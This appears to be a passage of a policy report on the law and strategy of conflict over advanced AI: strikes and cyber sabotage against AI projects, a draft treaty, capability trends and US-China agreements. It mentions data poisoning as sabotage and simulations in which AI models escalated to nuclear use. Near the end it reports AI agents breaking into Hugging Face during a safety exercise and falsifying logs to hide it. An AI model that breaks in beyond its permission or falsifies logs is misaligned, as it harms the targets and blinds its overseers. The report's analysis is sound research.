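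The strike would also have to be proportionate. Destroying one data centre might meet that condition but achieve little, because Arland's engineers could continue elsewhere. If Belmark had to destroy hundreds of sites, it might need nuclear weapons, as Mazarr fears the United States or China would. The International Court of Justice did not rule out that such weapons could be proportionate, but it told states to take their "profound risks" into account. It also said that force used in self-defence must comply with the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians.

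### If Arland might lose control

Suppose instead that Belmark trusts Arland's intentions but thinks nobody could control the finished system. Belmark's moral case may then be stronger, since it would be protecting Arland's people as well as its own, but its case for self-defence is weaker because there is no attacker. If an AI caused harm that nobody had ordered, whether Arland had used force at all would depend on intention and causation. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) examines both. If Belmark attacked before any harm occurred, it would have to argue that a possible accident counts as an imminent armed attack.

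Belmark would still have a legal complaint. The 1996 opinion recognises a general duty on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. A project that might escape everyone's control could arguably breach that duty, although this would stretch an environmental rule a long way. Even a clear breach would not justify bombing, because armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful, as the Court noted.

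Another possible defence is the plea of necessity, which is separate from the necessity condition in self-defence. Under the terms the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state may be excused for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The plea does not require an attacker, so it fits a fear that people will lose control of an AI. But it cannot excuse a breach of a rule from which no state may depart, and lawyers widely regard the ban on force as such a rule. The plea might excuse some hacking, but almost certainly not a missile strike.

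The Security Council could authorise force, since it can find a threat to the peace even if no state has attacked. If Arland could veto the resolution, Belmark would have to persuade Arland's leaders, who would also be in danger, not to veto it.

### Cyber sabotage

Belmark might prefer to sabotage the project through its computers. Whether that counts as force depends mainly on the damage it does. Malware that made the cooling fail until the chips burned would have much the same effect as a small bomb. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel reportedly created, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Corn and Jensen report that many people consider the attack a use of force, though no state has said so.

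If the sabotage amounted to force, Belmark would need the same justification as for a missile strike. It would also have to report the sabotage to the Security Council, which would be a problem if it wanted to keep its role secret.

Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations fall below the threshold of force. Their main example is data poisoning, in which a saboteur corrupts the data used to train an AI so that the system learns the wrong things. They compare sabotage to espionage, which international law does not forbid as such, and conclude that carefully designed operations could lawfully slow a rival. The same reasoning would apply to Chinese operations that poison American training data.

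Sabotage without force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say coercion depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. An operation meant to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of a protected choice, might count as coercion. Open sabotage under MAIM looks more likely to qualify than secret sabotage, because it is meant to make a government give up a project it would otherwise continue.

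States also disagree about whether hacking without coercion is lawful. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access to a state's computer systems as a violation, even if it does no damage. Under that view, Belmark's sabotage could entitle Arland to respond with countermeasures.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, taken to make another state stop its own breach of the law. It must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible. A state must usually ask the other to comply first, though it may act sooner in an emergency. Arland has not broken the law by building an AI, so Belmark cannot take countermeasures on that ground alone. If Arland had stolen the designs from Belmark's computers, that would be a breach on France's view. If Arland violated a treaty limiting AI, the breach would be clearer,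 and Belmark could disrupt a forbidden training run to make Arland comply. Permanently corrupting the model would be harder to defend because the damage could not be reversed.

### Threatening a strike

Article 2(4) forbids threats as well as attacks, so Belmark would not avoid these legal problems by announcing that it will bomb any data centre used to build superintelligence. Under the 1996 opinion, threatening to use force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. The judges gave the example of threatening a state to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". An order to stop developing an AI closely fits that description.

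MAIM differs in law from nuclear deterrence, although its supporters compare the two. The Court did not treat possessing nuclear weapons or having a policy of deterrence as automatically an unlawful threat. A nuclear power can say that it will use force only if attacked, which Article 51 may allow. Under MAIM, a state threatens force in response to research. If bombing the data centre would be unlawful, so is threatening to bomb it, even if the threat works and Belmark never launches a missile.

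This objection has limits. The 1996 opinion is advisory, and a vague statement of doctrine is harder to challenge than a warning to one government about one data centre. A threat of sabotage that falls short of force would not breach Article 2(4), though it might be unlawful intervention. But deterrence works better when the threat is clear, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends setting out the steps of escalation in advance. If those steps include missile strikes, the more precisely a government describes them, the easier it is to show that it has made an unlawful threat.

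An unlawful threat could also undermine the agreement it was meant to produce. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force. If Belmark's threat forced Arland to sign limits on AI, a later government of Arland could argue that the limits had never been binding.

### An agreement with its own right to strike

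In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would permit its members to attack AI projects. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

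Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The trigger is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or imminently intends to. This applies whether or not the target has joined. The draft includes several safeguards:

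- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council.
- Members must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.
- The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and why, as soon as security permits, and on what conditions it will stop.
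- The agreement's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. Scher and colleagues argue that similar agreements leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to limit. The safeguards are much more specific than anything in the American strategy of 2002. But a single member first decides whether the evidence is good enough. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and must approve inspections by consensus. If it also reviewed attacks by consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

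The draft bases Article XII on Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". This applies the imminence test to the forbidden research rather than to an attack. The precedents are also weak. They include Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, whose legality is heavily disputed.

The agreement could change what the law allows among its members. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, and accepting Article XII might count as consent in advance. Lawyers would dispute whether the state could still withdraw that consent when an attack was imminent. The agreement would also make the training it forbids unlawful for members, which could justify countermeasures short of force.

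States that have not joined are in a different position because a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, UN members' Charter obligations also prevail over their obligations under any other agreement. Article XII is therefore either unnecessary, because Article 51 already allows the treaty's members to attack an outsider's AI project, or ineffective, because it cannot create that right. The same problem arises for a state that withdraws after the required twelve months' notice, because the draft still exposes it to attack. If the attacks would be unlawful, announcing them in a treaty could also be an unlawful threat against every state outside it.

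The Security Council offers a sounder legal route. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had not signed the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could impose limits on AI in the same way and authorise force against a state that broke them. If the United States and China had already agreed on the limits, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

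### A promise of restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, try to reduce the motive for an attack instead. They propose that the United States promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI gives it the power to do so. Such a promise is hard to make believable, and they consider two methods of doing so, costly signals and foreclosure guarantees.

A costly signal is an action whose cost tells a rival something about a government's intentions or changes what the government would gain by breaking its word. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by using its AI to dominate a rival. It can signal restraint in four ways:

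- It can tie its hands by making a public promise that would be costly to break. If breaking it costs 20, the government still gains 80 by doing so, so the cost has to reach 100 before the promise holds.
- It can pay 20 now, whatever it does later. Domination then leaves it with 80 and restraint with −20, so domination is still worth 100 more.
- It can commit to paying 20 in instalments later, which has the same weakness.
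- It can hand over something worth 120 that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. This is enough to make domination unprofitable.

Patell and Guest call the last kind a reducible cost. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

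Even this may fail because of what they call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. If the gain from domination rose to 1,000, a deposit worth 120 would no longer deter the state, which might also be strong enough to take the chips back by force.

A government's intentions can also change, which creates a type-shift problem. Voters may elect a new leader, or power may make the current one more aggressive. A rival could correctly judge that today's American government is peaceful and still not know what a future government would do with superintelligence.

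A foreclosure guarantee is meant to solve both problems by making domination impossible. The United States might build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to help attack other countries no matter who gives the order. Such a refusal resembles the built-in rule Delaney considered, and would be just as hard for a rival to verify. Patell and Guest add that developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse requests, and that even an AI that refused to design weapons might make discoveries others could turn into weapons.

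They also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and neither side could make them misidentify who had attacked first.

Their more modest proposals include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI developers set for their models, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Even these would need careful wording. One past bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, which would have excluded an attack that machines finished in an afternoon.

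Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to abuse it. A less certain rival would need less reassurance. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain such an advantage and a 60 per cent chance that it would then abuse it, so the overall danger is 18 per cent. In the earlier calculation, a government that expected war to do it fairly little harm attacked once the danger exceeded about 16 per cent. If American promises cut the chance of abuse from 60 to 40 per cent, the danger falls to 12 per cent and the rival no longer attacks. The promises would also need to last only until the rival caught up.

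Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes such promises more credible. Their paper is dated 23 February 2026, five days before the United States attacked Iran during negotiations. A rival deciding whether to trust American restraint would now take that attack into account. A promise of restraint also wouldn't reassure Belmark if it feared that Arland could not control the system, because a government can only promise restraint in using an AI that it controls.

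## When AI develops faster than institutions can respond

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took nearly three years to negotiate, from the first American draft in August 1965 to the signing in July 1968. It took effect in March 1970, and France and China, which already had nuclear weapons by then, did not join until 1992. An agreement that limited AI, or that made a promise of restraint believable, could easily take as long. AI might change a great deal between the start of talks and the signing.

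METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated a recent doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber tasks, based on an 80 per cent success rate.

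At four months per doubling, a three-year negotiation spans nine doublings, and the length of task grows 512 times. At seven months it spans about five, and the length grows some 35 times. The same arithmetic applies to the main court cases on the use of force:

| Process | Time taken | Growth at four months per doubling | Growth at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua's case against the United States, 1984–86 | 2.2 years | 100 times | 14 times |
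| Non-Proliferation Treaty, first American draft to signing | 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, first American draft to taking effect | 4.5 years | 11,600 times | 210 times |
| Congo's case against Uganda, 1999–2005 | 6.5 years | 740,000 times | 2,300 times |
| Iran's *Oil Platforms* case, 1992–2003 | 11 years | 8.6 billion times | 475,000 times |

If the length of tasks a model can do doubled every four months, a model that started with one-hour tasks would, after eleven years, be doing tasks that take a person almost a million years. The trend must slow down long before that, so extrapolating it is useful only over a few years.

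Over the past three years it has held up fairly well. By METR's measure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could do tasks of about three and a half minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, could do tasks of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction that month lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

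The UN talks on autonomous weapons have been slower than any of these cases. Governments began discussing such weapons in Geneva in May 2014 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but they had no treaty at the start of 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a few states that want to keep their options open can delay all the others.

The length of the tasks an AI can do does not measure military power. A country whose AI can do tasks 512 times as long is not 512 times as likely to win a war. A long programming task may have no military use, while a modest improvement in finding submarines could matter a lot.

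Institutions can also act quickly. The Security Council voted on Russia's invasion of Ukraine the day after it began, and the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to stop less than three weeks after Ukraine sued. Neither the vote nor the order stopped the war. In July 1963 Averell Harriman and his British and Soviet counterparts agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in about ten days, but governments had been arguing about a test ban since the 1950s. Most of the delay comes from disagreement, which faster procedures would not remove.

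### Larger shifts and less time to check

Rapid progress could lead to war by shifting the balance of power too far before governments can agree on compensation. In the worked example of preventive war, a rising state could compensate its rival if the rival's chance of winning fell by 0.05 a year for three years, but not if it fell by 0.15 in a single year. The example assumes that the two states can strike a new deal every year. If the first deal takes three years to negotiate, even the slower decline may be too fast.

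The terms of a deal could go out of date too. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute limits the computing power used to train AI. As programmers learn to get better results from the same chips, a limit that was safe when talks began might be too loose by the time they end.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that suggests how much further institutions could fall behind. More than half saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast. At ten times the usual pace, a three-year negotiation would span thirty years of ordinary progress, about the time between the first atomic bomb and the multiple-warhead missiles of the mid-1970s. These are guesses about a technology that nobody has yet seen. The same experts gave AI only an even chance of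 outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, although many people now expect it sooner.

Advanced AI might also make agreements easier. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control and might even let states make binding commitments, which would remove the main cause of preventive war in Fearon's model. But it could do this only once it existed and both sides trusted it, and a fearful government would be most tempted to strike before then.

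Governments would also have less time to find out whether their fears were justified. The 120 more days of inspections that France had in mind for Iraq in 2003 would have done the United States and Britain little harm, but the length of tasks that AI can complete could double in that time. A government could spend 120 days establishing what a rival's AI system could do and then find that the rival had already replaced it.

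Intelligence agencies would be checking AI capabilities, which are hard to measure even in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and frequently wrong. They add that a government could enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy cyberattack had already compromised its systems. In a crisis, leaders would have to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data quickly, and some of it might be propaganda from a third country that wanted the other two to fight. A short deadline would then push leaders to act on what they already believed, as railway timetables did in July 1914.

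### When the evidence is a forecast

Governments may try to save time by having AI predict attacks. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2019), international law specialists Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray wrote that governments would inevitably use such systems to help decide whether and when to fight. They thought some decisions would become more accurate and easier to defend, but warned that governments might misuse the systems by mistake or deliberately abuse them to justify aggression.

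Suppose Belmark, the invented country from the earlier examples, has an AI forecast instead of the minutes of Arland's meeting. The AI has studied satellite pictures, fuel purchases and intercepted messages, and it estimates an 80 per cent chance that Arland will attack within a month. Belmark strikes first and reports to the Security Council that an attack by Arland was imminent. The other members could have judged whether the minutes were genuine, but they would struggle to assess the forecast. Belmark may be unable to explain how the system reached it, and publishing the data and the program would reveal Belmark's spies and show Arland how to fool the system next time.

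Most of the alarms from a very accurate system could still be false. Imagine that Belmark's AI checks every week whether Arland is about to attack. It raises the alarm in 99 per cent of the weeks when an attack is coming and 1 per cent of the others. If Arland attacks once in twenty years, or 1,040 weeks, the system will give about ten false alarms for every real one. Belmark would also struggle to confirm those percentages. Dan Reiter counted only 67 wars between states from 1816 to the 1990s, so no system has had many real attacks to learn from.

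A false alarm does little harm if Belmark has time to send a reconnaissance aircraft or telephone Arland, but it is much more dangerous if Belmark built the system because it thought it would not have time for either.

Forecasts could also weaken the test that the Nuremberg judges applied to the invasion of Norway, when they checked Germany's claim against its planners' own papers. Belmark's papers would show that its leaders sincerely believed a mistaken prediction. If they had adjusted the system until it predicted an attack, a court might discover this only by examining the program and its data, which Belmark would probably keep secret. Leaders can sway human analysts in a similar way, as Paul Pillar's account of the intelligence on Iraq suggests, but a judge can at least question the analysts.

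Toni Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University, leads a project on how AI could affect decisions to go to war. In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), she and Steven Miller identified four complications. AI might displace human judgement, leaders might accept its advice too readily, its advice might be impossible to explain, and it might worsen existing weaknesses in government organisations. The lack of explanation matters most for the law because the International Court treats necessity as an objective standard, which a state cannot meet just by showing that it trusted an AI system.

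In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people accept advice too readily. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about trained officers with lives at stake. But cabinet ministers may well know only a little about AI, like the participants who relied on it too much.

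AI models have also escalated conflicts when researchers put them in charge. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered or fully gave way. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. Nothing indicated to the models that real cities were at risk, and no government is known to have given an AI this kind of authority. The effect of the deadline is still worrying, because a crisis accelerated by AI would have many deadlines.

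Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent for automation, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to launch nuclear weapons if an attack had destroyed the leadership. They expect automated decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, which also have the strongest motive for preventive war. They accept that AI might sometimes decide more rationally than people. But it can miss things that people grasp intuitively, and there is extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading models. An enemy of both Arland and Belmark would not need to attack either country itself if it could trick Belmark's system into predicting an attack by Arland.

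### Whether slower would be safer

Sarah Kreps, an American political scientist, argues in a chapter that a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one. She says states miscalculate because they are uncertain about each other, and that this uncertainty is worst in the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows who is close to it. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

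Kreps also expects AGI to help. It might forecast the economic damage from sanctions, for example, or the chance that a blockade would escalate. Rival governments could keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them and presenting the results. If the systems gave similar forecasts, each side would have a better idea of how the other would interpret its actions.

Her argument depends on rivals being able to see each other's test results and the scale of their training runs, perhaps by tracking chips, auditing hardware or measuring data centres' electricity use. She acknowledges that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

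Kreps could be right that a shorter uncertain period is safer, but only if the faster pace does not raise the annual risk of war too much. A fifteen-year period with a 1 per cent annual risk carries a total risk of about 14 per cent. If faster development shortened the period to three years and raised the annual risk to 3 per cent, the total would fall to about 9 per cent. If it raised the annual risk to 6 per cent, the total would be about 17 per cent, and the slower pace would be safer. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

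Openness would also not solve the commitment problem, which arises even when both governments know exactly how power will shift. A clearer view of a rival's progress could reassure a government that had overestimated it, but could also persuade a government that had underestimated it of the need to act soon.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same volume, thinks the speed of competition is itself the danger. He observes that companies used to hold back new models for months while they tested them, whereas outside testing now often lasts days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also doubts that leading companies can stop capable foreign governments from stealing their models, so a country that races ahead may soon face rivals using the same systems more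 recklessly.

Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early, since Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, still failed about half the time on METR tasks that take a skilled person more than five hours. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so the two were partly describing different futures.

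Brundage's evidence about testing concerns commercial products and does not show that a fast race leads to war. But it weakens Kreps's case, which requires development to be both fast and open. Companies that cut testing to save a few weeks are unlikely to volunteer for outside inspections, and governments that think they are in a race have good reasons to keep secrets.

Others doubt that better AI will change the balance of power so quickly. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before an army can use them. The American atomic stockpile, for example, stayed small for several years after 1945. A country with a lead in AI would probably still need time to build aircraft and missiles and train crews, though it could launch cyberattacks without new factories.

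That delay gives both diplomats and a frightened rival more time to act. A government that expects to be helpless once the new weapons are ready has its best chance to attack while they are still being designed.

Leaders may also see little reason to start a war over a data centre because they don't believe AI is that dangerous. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

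### What governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides were to meet by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

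Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The superpowers agreed to set up that line in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, so institutions can respond quickly once a crisis has frightened leaders enough. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which AI incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

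In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without orders. The worry is realistic because in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If they had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A call from Washington might help, but the American government would first have to know what had happened. Triolo therefore thinks both countries need rules that require their companies to report serious incidents.

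The channel would do much less about a shift in power, because a government that fears a rival's lead already knows the lead is deliberate. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Such controls may slow Chinese AI but could strengthen China's fear of falling permanently behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

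It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation, and Xi said AI must always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. English-language coverage of the summit describes no separate session of the dialogue, so the governments may have missed the November date or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

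Bessent described the most specific result the next day, saying both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the White House included the 2024 understanding in its written account of that meeting, whereas VOA reports that no written statement from Shenzhen contains the new one.

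TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI but had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Even if both governments kept to it strictly, the understanding would not cover a forecast like Belmark's, because a president who orders a strike on the basis of an AI's prediction is a human involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He added that nobody has yet developed enough concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start a war.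 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.
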